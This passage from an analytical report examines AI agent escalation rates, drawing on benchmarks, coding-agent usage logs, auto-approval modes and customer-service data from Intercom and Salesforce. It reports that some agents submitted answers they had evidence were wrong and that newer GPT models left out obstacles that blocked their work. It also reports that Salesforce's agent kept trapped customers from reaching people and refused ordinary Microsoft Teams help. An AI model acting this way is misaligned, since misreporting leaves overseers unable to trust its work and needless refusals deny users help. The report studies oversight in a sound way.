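Later models do much better. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 80% and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77%. These scores appear to be the share of all 300 tasks that a model solved in at least one of three tries. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 38% on the leaderboard and 24% in the paper, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable, but the leaderboard can still show a trend.

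| Developer | Leaderboard scores, older models first |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 10%; GPT-5.5: 40%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 32%; GPT-6 Astra: 65%; GPT-6.1 Terra: 68% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6: 38%; Opus 4.7: 42%; Opus 4.8: 35%; Opus 5: 57%; Opus 5.5: 59% |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 35%; Gemini 4 Argon: 62%; Gemini 4 Carbon: 50% |

The rise is large but uneven. The dips at GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 could be due to chance, since each score has a margin of error of about five or six points. The drop from Gemini 4 Argon to Carbon is probably too large to be chance, which suggests that a developer can make a model worse at asking for help while improving it in other ways.

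By the same rough arithmetic, a model that solves 80% of tasks in three tries finds about four in five gaps. The true share could be lower, because two-thirds of the tasks are public and the model may have seen some of the answers in training. The early results clearly understate what current agents can do, but the best agents probably still miss a fair number of gaps.

### Training a model to ask

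Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desirable behaviour. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the task, it gained up to one more point, in proportion to the share of gaps it had found. It received no reward for solving the task.

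Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *HiL-Bench* that training a model raised its Ask-F1 by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. The model also solved more tasks. Training on database tasks alone improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so it seems to have learned something general about noticing gaps. The evidence is fairly thin, since each test used only 30 tasks that the model hadn't trained on.

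The reward also determines how readily the model asks. In a task with four gaps, a useful question earns 0.3 points plus 0.25 at the end, or 0.55 in total, while a useless one loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the chance of hitting a gap is above about 15%. If the penalty for a useless question were 0.55, the break-even chance would be 50%, and the same model would presumably learn to ask much less. The developer has to choose these numbers, and the choice affects the escalation rate of every customer who uses the model.

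### Thresholds that nobody chose

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this kind of habit directly in eight language models. The models predicted decisions and events from real records, such as whether a lender had approved an application or a hotel guest had cancelled. In the first turn of a conversation, a model received a case and a hint about how reliable a simple rule was for cases like it, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. It then made a prediction. In the second turn, it saw its prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

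All eight models escalated less when their predictions were more accurate, but their overall escalation rates differed widely. To compare them, the researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which it crossed 50%, which they call the model's implicit threshold. The last column of the table applies the cost rule in reverse to show how bad an error would have to be, relative to a review, to justify that threshold.

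| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost of an error, in reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None high enough |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | None high enough |

A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if it were always right. Nobody had told the models what errors or reviews cost, so these thresholds must come from their training. Model size doesn't predict the thresholds. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, while GPT-5-mini was much less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. These are not the latest models, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. But if the camera shop replaced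 one model with another from the same company, its review queue could still grow or shrink even if its orders stayed the same.

The researchers then removed the hints to infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy. If a model escalated 30% of cases without a hint, they used the hinted accuracy at which it had also escalated 30%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type, or 66%. The measure is indirect, and it is less reliable for models whose escalation rates didn't fall steadily as the hinted accuracy rose. GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but it was 38 points too low on one group of loan applications and 27 points too high on one group of Wikipedia comments.

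How much a model overestimated its accuracy was largely unrelated to how often it escalated. Mixtral 8x7B greatly overestimated its accuracy and still escalated most cases, whereas GPT-5-mini slightly underestimated its accuracy in most groups and rarely escalated. An operator therefore can't infer a model's confidence from its escalation rate.

### Telling models what errors cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as an escalation, so the right threshold is 75%. The table shows how often each model made the choice this threshold requires.

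| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No costs given, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs given | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs given and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone didn't help Qwen. Its predictions became more accurate, but it also escalated less and acted on too many doubtful answers. When given both the costs and time to reason, the two models made far better choices, though Qwen still chose wrong about one time in five.

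Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked even better. The examples showed Qwen how to read the accuracy from the hint and apply the cost rule. The fine-tuned model chose correctly almost every time, even on film recommendations, which weren't in its training examples.

When the researchers took the hint away, the trained model made up an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and correctly applied the rule to that wrong figure. Its choices were right about 84% of the time overall, but only 48% to 68% of the time when an error counted as much as four reviews and the exact accuracy mattered most. Training had taught it how to weigh errors against reviews, but not how likely it was to be right. An agent fixing a program or counting pit stops gets no such hint, so it has to estimate its own accuracy.

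### What a low rate can hide

If the agent counts pit stops under 25 seconds without asking what "quick" means, its log shows a finished task and no escalations. The analyst sees a plausible number and may never learn that the cutoff should have been 22 seconds. Asking would have raised the agent's escalation rate but given the right answer, so a low rate is a good sign only if someone also checks the finished work.

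In some HiL-Bench failures, the agent went ahead despite evidence that it was wrong. In one database task, the documentation stated that a column called economic_resilience didn't exist, but GPT-5.4 used it anyway to represent "stable economic conditions". Trinh and colleagues also looked at 20 database failures in which Claude Opus 4.6 had the ask_human tool and either pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In 8 of them, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong and still submitted it.

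Newer models can still fail to mention problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests these models, released in November 2026, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. But they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. If an agent mentions the missing file when it finishes, the user can correct the work even if the agent never stopped to ask.

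It can also be unclear whether an agent has escalated. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can send a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If nobody answers, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but waits for input on consequential decisions. A company could therefore record an escalation whenever the agent asks a question, or only when it stops to wait for the answer. Some of these questions will never get a human answer, just as some transactions expire in Adyen's review queue.

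### Mistakes on easy questions

Agents also make mistakes when they have all the facts and the question is clear. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The researchers kept a family only if at least three of four people solved its original question, and dropped any that an audit found ambiguous.

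The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. On average, they got all four variants right on all four tries in 86% of families. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, it would get all 16 answers right in only 61% of families, so the mistakes must cluster in particular families. These results overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

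Label noise and missing information can't explain many of these errors, because the inputs allowed nearly perfect confidence and the models fell short of it. An agent is also unlikely to ask for help with a picture if it judges its own reading to be correct. An operator could run each question several times and escalate when the answers differ, which would catch inconsistent mistakes but not those the model repeats every time.

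Routine human checks might not help. People working without calculators or other tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly, and Kelly and colleagues attribute all the wrong answers to human error. Giving people a random selection of these questions would lower accuracy. People would help only on the few questions the model is likely to get wrong, which are hard to identify in advance.

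### Asking a stronger model

An agent can also pass a difficult case to a more capable model. This isn't a deferral, because no person is involved, but it affects which cases eventually reach people. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, works out when a cheap "junior" model should hand over to an expensive "senior" one partway through an answer. At the last step, it should do so if its chance of being right is below

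senior model's accuracy − (handover cost / error cost).

This has the same form as the threshold for a human reviewer who makes mistakes. In Shaikh's simulation, the senior model is right 90% of the time and a handover is penalized 15% as much as an error, so the final threshold is 75%. Earlier in the answer, the best threshold is only 2% to 8%, because another step adds very little penalty and may show whether the junior model is on the right track. With these thresholds, the junior model hands over 40% of queries and the pair gets 96.0% right. A simpler rule that ignores the value of waiting hands over 68%, mostly at the first step, and gets 93.4% right. The 96% is higher than the senior model's own accuracy only because the simulation assumes the senior is equally good at hard and easy queries.

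Shaikh also simulated a junior model that was sometimes confidently wrong. When the model was as confident in 30% of its failures as in its successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the handover rate fell from 47% to 37%. Someone who tracked only the handover rate would have thought the model was improving.

In a first test with real models, a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters could hand over to one with 7 billion. Handing over partway through an answer worked better than waiting to check the finished answer, at equal cost. Both models are tiny by current standards, so the result only modestly supports the method and gives little evidence of how often a leading agent would need help.

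If a junior model hands over 40% of cases and a senior model settles 90% of those, people see only 4%. This works when the junior model hands cases over because it is too weak to settle them. A stronger model might notice sooner that "quick" is undefined, but only the analyst knows the definition. It also couldn't approve a payment that company policy reserves for a manager. Chains of models should therefore remove many of the cases that people now get because a model is weak, but not those that need a private fact or someone's authority.

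### How often do gaps occur at work?

HiL-Bench can't show how often agents would escalate at work. Each of its tasks contains at least three gaps, so a perfect agent would escalate on every task. The rate at work depends heavily on what share of tasks have a gap.

Suppose an agent asks for help in 90% of tasks that have a gap and 10% of tasks that don't. If half of all tasks have a gap, it asks for help in 50% of tasks, and 90% of those requests are useful. If only 5% have a gap, it asks in 14% of tasks, and about two-thirds of those requests are unnecessary. HiL-Bench can't supply the 10% figure either, because it didn't test how often agents ask when nothing is missing.

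The planted gaps are also harder than many real ones because the annotators discarded any with a sensible default. In ordinary work, an agent can often use the default and let the user correct it, which may take less effort than asking. The simulated colleague answers every well-aimed question immediately, while a real one may be in a meeting or may not know the answer. Scale Labs also tells the agents that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask when they can't resolve something, which probably makes them ask more often.

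In a workplace, people can fill a gap in an agent's information permanently. Once the analyst has defined "a quick pit stop", someone can add the definition to the database's documentation, and later agents won't have to ask. HiL-Bench can't measure this effect because nothing carries over from one task to the next. If a company records the answers, escalations over missing facts should fall for a while even if the model never changes, much as E-Verify's mismatches fell when officials added the naturalisation records. The decline would stop once new projects raised questions as fast as people recorded answers to old ones.

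## Usage data from coding agents

Suppose a developer at the camera shop asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to make the checkout page load faster. Claude reads files, edits code and runs tests until it finishes, it asks a question, or the developer interrupts it. That stretch of work is called a turn, and a session can contain many turns. Researchers can use logs of ordinary work to measure how often agents stop when nobody has deliberately left gaps in the task.

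### What Anthropic counted

In February 2026, Anthropic published figures from Claude Code and its public API, the service that other companies use to build agents on Claude. For the API, it counted tool calls, which are single actions such as editing a file, because it can't link a customer's requests into sessions.

| Measure | Unit and sample | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full automatic approval | Sessions of users who joined after 19 September 2025 | About 20% for new users, over 40% by 750 sessions |
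| Interruptions by the user | Turns of the same users | 5% after about 10 sessions, about 9% for experienced users |
| Interventions by Anthropic staff | Average per session, August to December 2025 | Fell from 5.4 to 3.3 |
| Longest turns (99.9th percentile) | All interactive turns, October 2025 to January 2026 | Rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 |
| A person appears to be involved | 998,481 API tool calls | 73% |

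None of these measures is an escalation rate, and they have different denominators. Automatic approval and interruptions can both rise with experience because new users approve each action in advance and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic expects the interruption rate to level off as users settle into a way of working, which would be a plateau in users' behaviour rather than in the model's ability.

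On the API, people were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks and 67% for the most complex. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. If risk alone determined supervision, the complex tasks would probably get more of it than the simple ones.

### Why Claude stops

Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The last column matches each reason to the explanations for a plateau.

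| Reason Claude stopped | Share | Closest explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Human preference |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Missing information |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Missing information |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | Missing information and authority |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Authority |

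Missing information accounts for 34% of the stops, or 46% if credentials are included. Preference accounts for 35%, and authority for between 11% and 23%. Some of these stops would be easy to remove. For example, if the shop gave Claude access to its test server, Claude could gather many of the diagnostics itself.

Little in this list resembles label noise. Two developers might choose different approaches to the checkout page, but Claude has to satisfy only the one who asked. Distribution shift isn't on the list, but it could still occur, because the list covers only the times when Claude stopped, and the planted-gap tests showed that agents often carry on when they should ask.

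Most of these figures depend on Claude's judgment. If Claude stopped because it was stuck and offered the user two ways forward, it could have classified the stop as a choice between approaches. The researchers couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand because of privacy rules. Where they could check Claude's work, it sometimes identified human involvement when there was none, so the API percentages are probably too high. Anthropic also sells the agent and benefits if customers trust it with more work.

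*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check, using nearly 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Anthropic, by contrast, had found that Claude asked more often than users interrupted. The open-source developers may give more precise instructions, or the two teams may have counted questions differently.

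Users in this sample also pushed back after about 46% of prompts, usually by correcting the work or reporting a failure, which is about 15 objections for every question Claude asked. People were therefore involved in more turns than the 3% that Claude escalated.

Users interrupted agents at a stable rate over the eight months of data, even as the share of sessions in which the agent wrote virtually all the committed code rose from under 20% to over 50%. Eight months is too short to establish a plateau.

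### Could the models do more alone?

Anthropic argues that its models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and calls the difference a deployment overhang. The longest turns grew longer gradually instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell. Anthropic also cites an estimate by METR, a research group that tests AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours.

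The METR estimate is weak support because it measures how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent runs, and because few people would leave an agent alone with work that it fails half the time. By Chow's rule, they should leave it alone only if a failure is less than twice as bad as having to check the work. The staff figures are ambiguous because Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 during those months. Staff may have intervened less because the new models were more capable and needed less help, which would not be evidence of unused ability.

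Changes in who uses the product may explain some of the other trends. Anyone who joined after 19 September and reached 750 sessions before the study was published must have averaged about five sessions a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than others to trust an agent from the start. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled.

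Tasks are getting harder too. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly users of OpenAI's Codex increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Longer turns could therefore reflect bigger tasks as well as greater trust.

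A shift to harder tasks can also hide an improvement in the model. Anthropic found that Claude asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Suppose an agent asks in 2% of turns on simple tasks and 5% on complex ones, and complex tasks grow from 20% of turns to 60%. Its escalation rate would rise from 2.6% to 3.8%. A better model that asked a third less often on both kinds of task would bring the rate back down to about 2.5%, so the company would see a plateau despite the improvement.

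Johnston and colleagues also provide some support for an overhang. About two-thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never ran two agents at once during a week in June, whereas 29% of OpenAI's staff ran five or more. The outside users could probably have delegated more with the same tool. But OpenAI's staff know the models unusually well and face no usage limits, so others might not get the same results.

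### When another model gives permission

Developers have since come closer to a direct test by changing who approves an agent's actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Codex mode in which a second agent handles requests that would otherwise go to the user. The first agent works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit files and run commands, and needs approval for anything outside it. The paper illustrates the mode's effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI.

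| Stage | Actions |
| --- | --- |
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Needed approval | 720 |
| Approved by the second agent | 713 |
| Refused, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which Codex asked the user | 3 |

The deferral rate for permissions fell from 7.2% of actions to 0.03% when OpenAI had a second agent do the approving. Trębacz and colleagues put the general reduction at roughly 200 times. The agent doing the work didn't have to improve, so the earlier rate came from a business threshold. Model progress still mattered indirectly, because OpenAI needed a second agent it could trust.

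Anthropic made a similar change for most Claude Code users in August 2026. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives some of the reasons for the switch. Users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

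Users changed the outcome of about 3 in 100 permission requests and 39 in 100 plans. The 97% approval rate for permissions doesn't show that 97% of the actions were safe, because many users probably approved requests without reading them. These figures support the overhang claim for routine permissions but not for plans, where users often wanted something different.

A second agent can also answer some questions. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), agents translated six programs and raised 125 escalations. Another agent settled 96 (77%) and passed the other 29 to the user. At least 17 of those 29 concerned what the user wanted, such as whether the new program had to pass every test. The sample is small, but it fits the pattern in Anthropic's list.

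Some customers also make decisions themselves that they could leave to the agent. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, who set Claude Code not to approve Slack messages or emails to other people by itself. An engineer at the software company Gusto checks each action when Claude works on live infrastructure, reasoning that the engineer is still responsible for the result. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so these examples don't show how common such practices are.

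### Limits on the number of steps

Outside coding, many companies let their agents do much less before a person intervenes. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents, most often for finance, technology and corporate services. Among 60 systems in production or pilot use, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Research prototypes ran for considerably longer. In interviews, teams said they limited the steps to keep the agents reliable.

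With a limit of ten steps or fewer, a person is involved at least once every ten or so steps, far more often than in the Codex example. The survey dates from 2025, before either company introduced automatic approval, so the limits may have loosened since. But companies have more reason to keep the limit low when mistakes are harder to catch than in programming, where people can test an agent's work by running it. Pan and colleagues describe an insurance agent whose mistakes may come to light only through a financial loss or a delay in a patient's approval.

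Even among programmers, the limit on an agent's autonomy depends heavily on who sets it. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 28% of the variation, and differences between activities explained 2%. If agents' abilities were the main constraint, the activity should have mattered more.

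Most of these developers wanted an agent to check in before changing critical or security-sensitive code (65%) and when instructions were ambiguous (57%). When asked what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, most said reliability, but in more than half of the responses they also asked for firm limits, visible actions or changes that are easy to undo. A more accurate model wouldn't meet those demands by itself.

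### Who reviews the code?

When the agent finishes the checkout page, the developer usually submits the change as a pull request, and a colleague decides whether to add it to the shop's software. A company that removes every permission prompt may still defer this decision to a person. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code that agents write.

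He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
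| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Review capacity explains these changes well. If each reviewer had kept commenting on the same number of pull requests, the share with a comment would have fallen from 39% to about 19%, close to the actual 21%. By the same calculation, the share with any human review would have fallen to 43%, but it stayed at 68% because reviewers approved many more pull requests without comment. AI-written pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, so the fall doesn't seem to reflect special trust in AI-written code.

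The company let more changes bypass human review, using AI reviewers and automatic approval, rather than reviewing faster. The model by Saketos and colleagues predicts this response to a long queue. Among pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth had once taken more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

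The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which suggests that quality didn't collapse, although this measure can miss security holes and code that is hard to maintain. The company gave its developers unlimited AI tools, so its reviewers may have been under more pressure than most.

Public projects for AI research show a more uneven pattern. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), from early 2024 to mid-2026 people consistently reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8 points lower, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among people who run fleets of agents, the review rate dropped below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before they used agents, so part of the difference comes from how they already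 worked.

Human review therefore limits how much code gets careful attention, but not necessarily how much code a company ships. If the company that He and colleagues studied doubled its output again with the same reviewers working at the same pace, only about one pull request in ten would get a written comment from a person.

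## Company reports on customer-service agents and robotaxis

Customer-service agents seem to be the clearest case of a deferral rate that keeps falling. Fin, Intercom's agent, resolved 23% of questions when it launched in 2023 and 76% by mid-2026. But Intercom charges for every resolution and decides what counts as one. Also, an unresolved chat doesn't always reach a person.

### Fin's rising average

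When a shop's customer types "it's broken", Fin tries to work out what the problem is, then writes an answer from the shop's help articles and checks it before sending. The company says a separate model decides whether to carry on, offer a person or hand over, and cites any of the shop's rules that apply. A handoff can therefore result from the agent's limits or from a threshold the shop has set.

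The table shows the averages Intercom has published. The first two come from *Meet Fin 2*, the talk that launched Fin's second version, and the third from an undated Intercom page. The 67% comes from Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026), and the 76% from a sales page by the company, which now calls itself Fin.

| Date | Average resolution rate | Unresolved | Customers using Fin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
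| Launch, 2023 | 23% | 77% | – |
| 2024 | 51% | 49% | – |
| Probably early 2025 | 54% | 46% | – |
| March 2026 | 67% | 33% | Over 7,000 |
| About June 2026 | 76% | 24% | Over 12,000 |

Two sources also give a figure of about 73%, which is a test score rather than an average across customers. Fin's *AI Resolution Rate* reports that Fin scored 73% in head-to-head tests, where two rivals scored 49% and 50%. Franzen, in *Intercom's new post-trained Fin Apex 1.0*, reports 73.1% as the benchmark score of Apex, Intercom's own language model.

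The unresolved share fell by more than two-thirds in about three years, so it has not plateaued. Fin says its average resolution rate rises by about a point a month. That fits the figures from 2024 to March 2026, but the nine-point rise over roughly the next three months looks odd.

Apex may explain part of the jump. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* reports that one large gaming customer's rate rose from 68% to 75% overnight when the new model took over. Intercom had never seen such a large gain from a single improvement, so most customers presumably gained less. On the benchmark, Apex beat the two general-purpose models by only 2.0 and 3.5 points. The company also changed the denominator in summer 2026, and it is unclear whether the 76% already used the new definition. Fin gives the same 76% for "8,000+" customers on one page and "12,000+" on another, so at least one page is probably out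 of date.

The earlier rise is easier to believe. Intercom ran more than 120 experiments between the first two versions. Many raised the resolution rate but also led Fin to make up more answers, and Intercom insisted that the rate of made-up answers not rise. Because Fin had a limit on errors and no review quota, its resolution rate is a fairer measure of model progress than the review rate at a shop whose five analysts always review 500 orders. Intercom also seems to have counted resolutions in much the same way throughout, since an older help page describes nearly the same rules.

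Even the earlier figures call for caution. Businesses that get poor results from Fin can stop using it, which removes them from the average. Intercom has also previously advertised a higher rate than its data showed. In *What is considered a good Fin resolution rate?* (2023), a new user quotes its website as promising to resolve 50% of questions, a few months after Fin launched with an actual rate of 23%.

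### When nobody picks up the chat

The pricing rules published by Fin are the best guide to what the company counts. It charges $0.99 for each successful outcome.

| How the chat ends | Counts as resolved | Charged | Reaches a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The customer confirms that the answer helped | Yes | Yes | No |
| The customer is silent for 24 hours after an answer | Yes | Yes | No |
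| The customer never replies to a question from Fin | No | No | No |
| Fin follows a client's procedure that ends in a handoff | No | Yes | Usually |
| The customer asks for a person, or Fin detects frustration | No | No | Yes |

Suppose Fin takes part in 1,000 chats and resolves 760. Of the other 240 customers, 90 never answer its questions and 150 reach a person. The deferral rate is then 15%, lower than the 24% of chats that Fin didn't resolve. But if 50 of the customers counted as "resolved" left frustrated without saying so, then 20% of all customers needed a person and a quarter of those didn't get one.

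Fin confirms that when a frustrated customer just leaves, it counts and bills the conversation as a resolution. Yet *AI Resolution Rate* says Fin counts only "genuine, positive resolutions", and advises buyers to ask other vendors whether they count inactivity as success. Fin cancels a resolution if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, but a customer who phones instead would presumably still count as resolved. A chat also counts as resolved if an employee joins after Fin has answered and the customer hasn't asked for more help.

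A vendor could count far more cases as resolved than its customers would. *AI Resolution Rate* cites Gartner surveys in which vendors reported resolving 65% of self-service cases, while 14% of customers felt that their issue was fully resolved. Those surveys cover self-service in general, so they don't show that Fin's figure is wrong by that much.

Some conversations never involve Fin. The company multiplies the share of conversations that do by Fin's resolution rate to get what it calls the automation rate. Among the ten best customers in each industry, involvement averaged 91%, resolution 85% and automation 78%. Salesforce (2026), announcing that it would buy Fin for about $3.6 billion, described the 76% resolution rate as a share of "support volume", which confuses resolution with automation. Even with 91% involvement, a 76% resolution rate would mean automating only 69% of the volume.

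According to Fin's *Sunday Edition #15* (2026), Fin took part in 97% of conversations at Intercom's own support desk by late November 2025 and resolved 83% of those, or 81% of the total. Intercom's *Transformation in action* puts the initial resolution rate at just over 25% and adds that demand has grown by more than 300% since 2022. If demand quadrupled and all the remaining 19% reached people, the staff would still get about three-quarters as many conversations as in 2022, despite the large fall in the deferral rate.

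### Stuck near 50%

The average also doesn't show that some customers' resolution rates have stopped rising. In *Past the 50% plateau*, Conor Pendergrast (2026) describes teams that reach a resolution rate of about 50% with Fin and then find that adding help articles makes no difference. *AI Resolution Rate* similarly puts the limit for purely informational answers at 40% to 50%.

Intercom's *The hardest percentages* explains the limit with three kinds of question. Fin can tell a customer whether a shop offers next-day shipping abroad by reading a help article. To say where the customer's parcel is, it needs that customer's order record. If the parcel arrives damaged, Fin has to check the return window and the payment, judge the claim and issue a refund. A help article can't supply the order record or authorize the refund, so the second kind of question is a clear case of missing information,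 and the third often involves missing authority as well.

Intercom sells a remedy called Procedures, a feature that lets Fin use other systems and carry out tasks in several steps. In a test that randomly withheld the feature from 5% of eligible conversations, customer satisfaction was 29% higher when Procedures ran. This is better evidence than most vendors offer, because random assignment rules out that only the easier cases got the feature. But the published result doesn't include resolution rates, so it doesn't show how much of the plateau disappears when Fin can act.

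Pupil Progress, a school-software company, got past the plateau mostly by improving its help articles. *How Pupil Progress went from 55% to 75% Fin Resolution Rate* (Conor, 2025) reports that the company's resolution rate was stuck at about 55%, then rose to 75% in two months and stayed between 75% and 80%. The company rewrote its help centre and tailored answers to each user's role. It also moved Fin to the front of its support process, which may have brought in easier questions. Even so, a team at 50% may still be able to resolve more questions by improving its articles.

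Intercom says that even with Procedures, teams are held back by missing connections to other systems and rules requiring human approval. So it added a way for Fin to pause, ask an employee to check something or approve a refund, and then continue the chat. Pendergrast demonstrates this with a subscription downgrade, in which the employee clicks once and Fin does the rest. This is still an escalation, but it takes the employee seconds instead of a whole conversation. If many firms work this way, escalation rates could stay flat while the human work they require shrinks.

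The reverse can happen when the agent takes only the easy cases. In Intercom's example, a support team gets ten password resets for every refund dispute, but a dispute takes thirty minutes and a reset takes five. An agent that handles every reset and defers every dispute has a deferral rate of 9% by case and 37.5% by staff time.

New products also create new questions. When Intercom launches a product or feature, it aims for Fin to resolve at least half of the issues customers raise about it, compared with the 81% Fin resolves overall. This is a mild form of distribution shift, and a company that launches something every month will keep creating new questions for its human agents.

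### Salesforce's 1% handoff rate

The business-software company Salesforce put its own agent, Agentforce, on its help site in October 2024. The agent began with about a tenth of the site's traffic and held 126 conversations in the first week, few enough that Bernard Slowey, the executive in charge, and his team could read every one.

At one point, Agentforce was handing only 1% of conversations to people, and Slowey told VentureBeat that the team was "literally high fiving each other". When the team read the conversations, they found that customers had been asking for a person while the agent kept trying to help, and that many were frustrated. Salesforce made it easier to reach an engineer, the handoff rate rose to about 5%, and customer satisfaction improved.

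Under Chow's rule, the agent had ignored part of the harm of carrying on, because a trapped customer loses time and patience even if the agent eventually finds the right answer. A fivefold increase in deferrals was therefore an improvement. Nobody could have learned this from the handoff rate, because the low rate that looked like success came when the service was at its worst.

Slowey gave a different history in *Salesforce Crosses 1 Million Agentforce Conversations*, where the rate fell from 26% at launch to 5%. Both accounts date from around July 2025. They are consistent if the rate was 26% in the first few weeks, fell to 1%, and then rose to 5% after the team read the conversations. That seems the most likely sequence, although VentureBeat describes the 1% as the initial rate and Salesforce hasn't published monthly figures that would confirm the order. If this is right, 26% and 5% are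 both accurate, but quoting only those two figures leaves out the period when customers were trapped.

Salesforce apparently chose the later rate. In Salesforce's *Lessons from 500,000 Agentforce Customer Conversations* (2025), Slowey calls a 4% handoff rate "purposeful" and says the company doesn't aim to lower it. Agentforce sends every question about contract renewals to a person, even when it could answer, so a stronger model wouldn't reduce those handoffs.

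Another rule caused failures unrelated to the model's ability. Salesforce had given Agentforce a list of competitors not to discuss. The list included Microsoft, so the agent refused to help customers connect Microsoft Teams to Salesforce. The company replaced the list with a general instruction to act in Salesforce's best interest.

### What happened to the other 11%?

In mid-2025, Salesforce reported that Agentforce resolved 84% of questions and handed about 5% to people. The other 11% or so were neither resolved nor handed over. Some of those customers probably gave up, and others may have opened a support case later. Joe Inzerillo, Salesforce's chief digital officer, nevertheless described the 95% that were not handed over as almost entirely solved.

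Support cases fell by only 5%, even though Agentforce was resolving most of its conversations. Many of those conversations must have replaced a search of the help site, or no contact at all, rather than a case handled by an engineer. Slowey also found that customers asked the agent questions they might have been embarrassed to ask a person. Attracting extra easy questions lowers an agent's deferral rate without saving anyone much work.

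People also handle inquiries that never go through the agent. *Salesforce's AI Agents Are Now Outworking Its Human Support Teams* (Fisher, 2026) reports that Agentforce had handled 4 million inquiries by May 2026, twice as many as human staff. People therefore handled about 2 million, or a third of the total. If the agent had handed over 5% of its 4 million, that would account for only 200,000 of the inquiries people handled.

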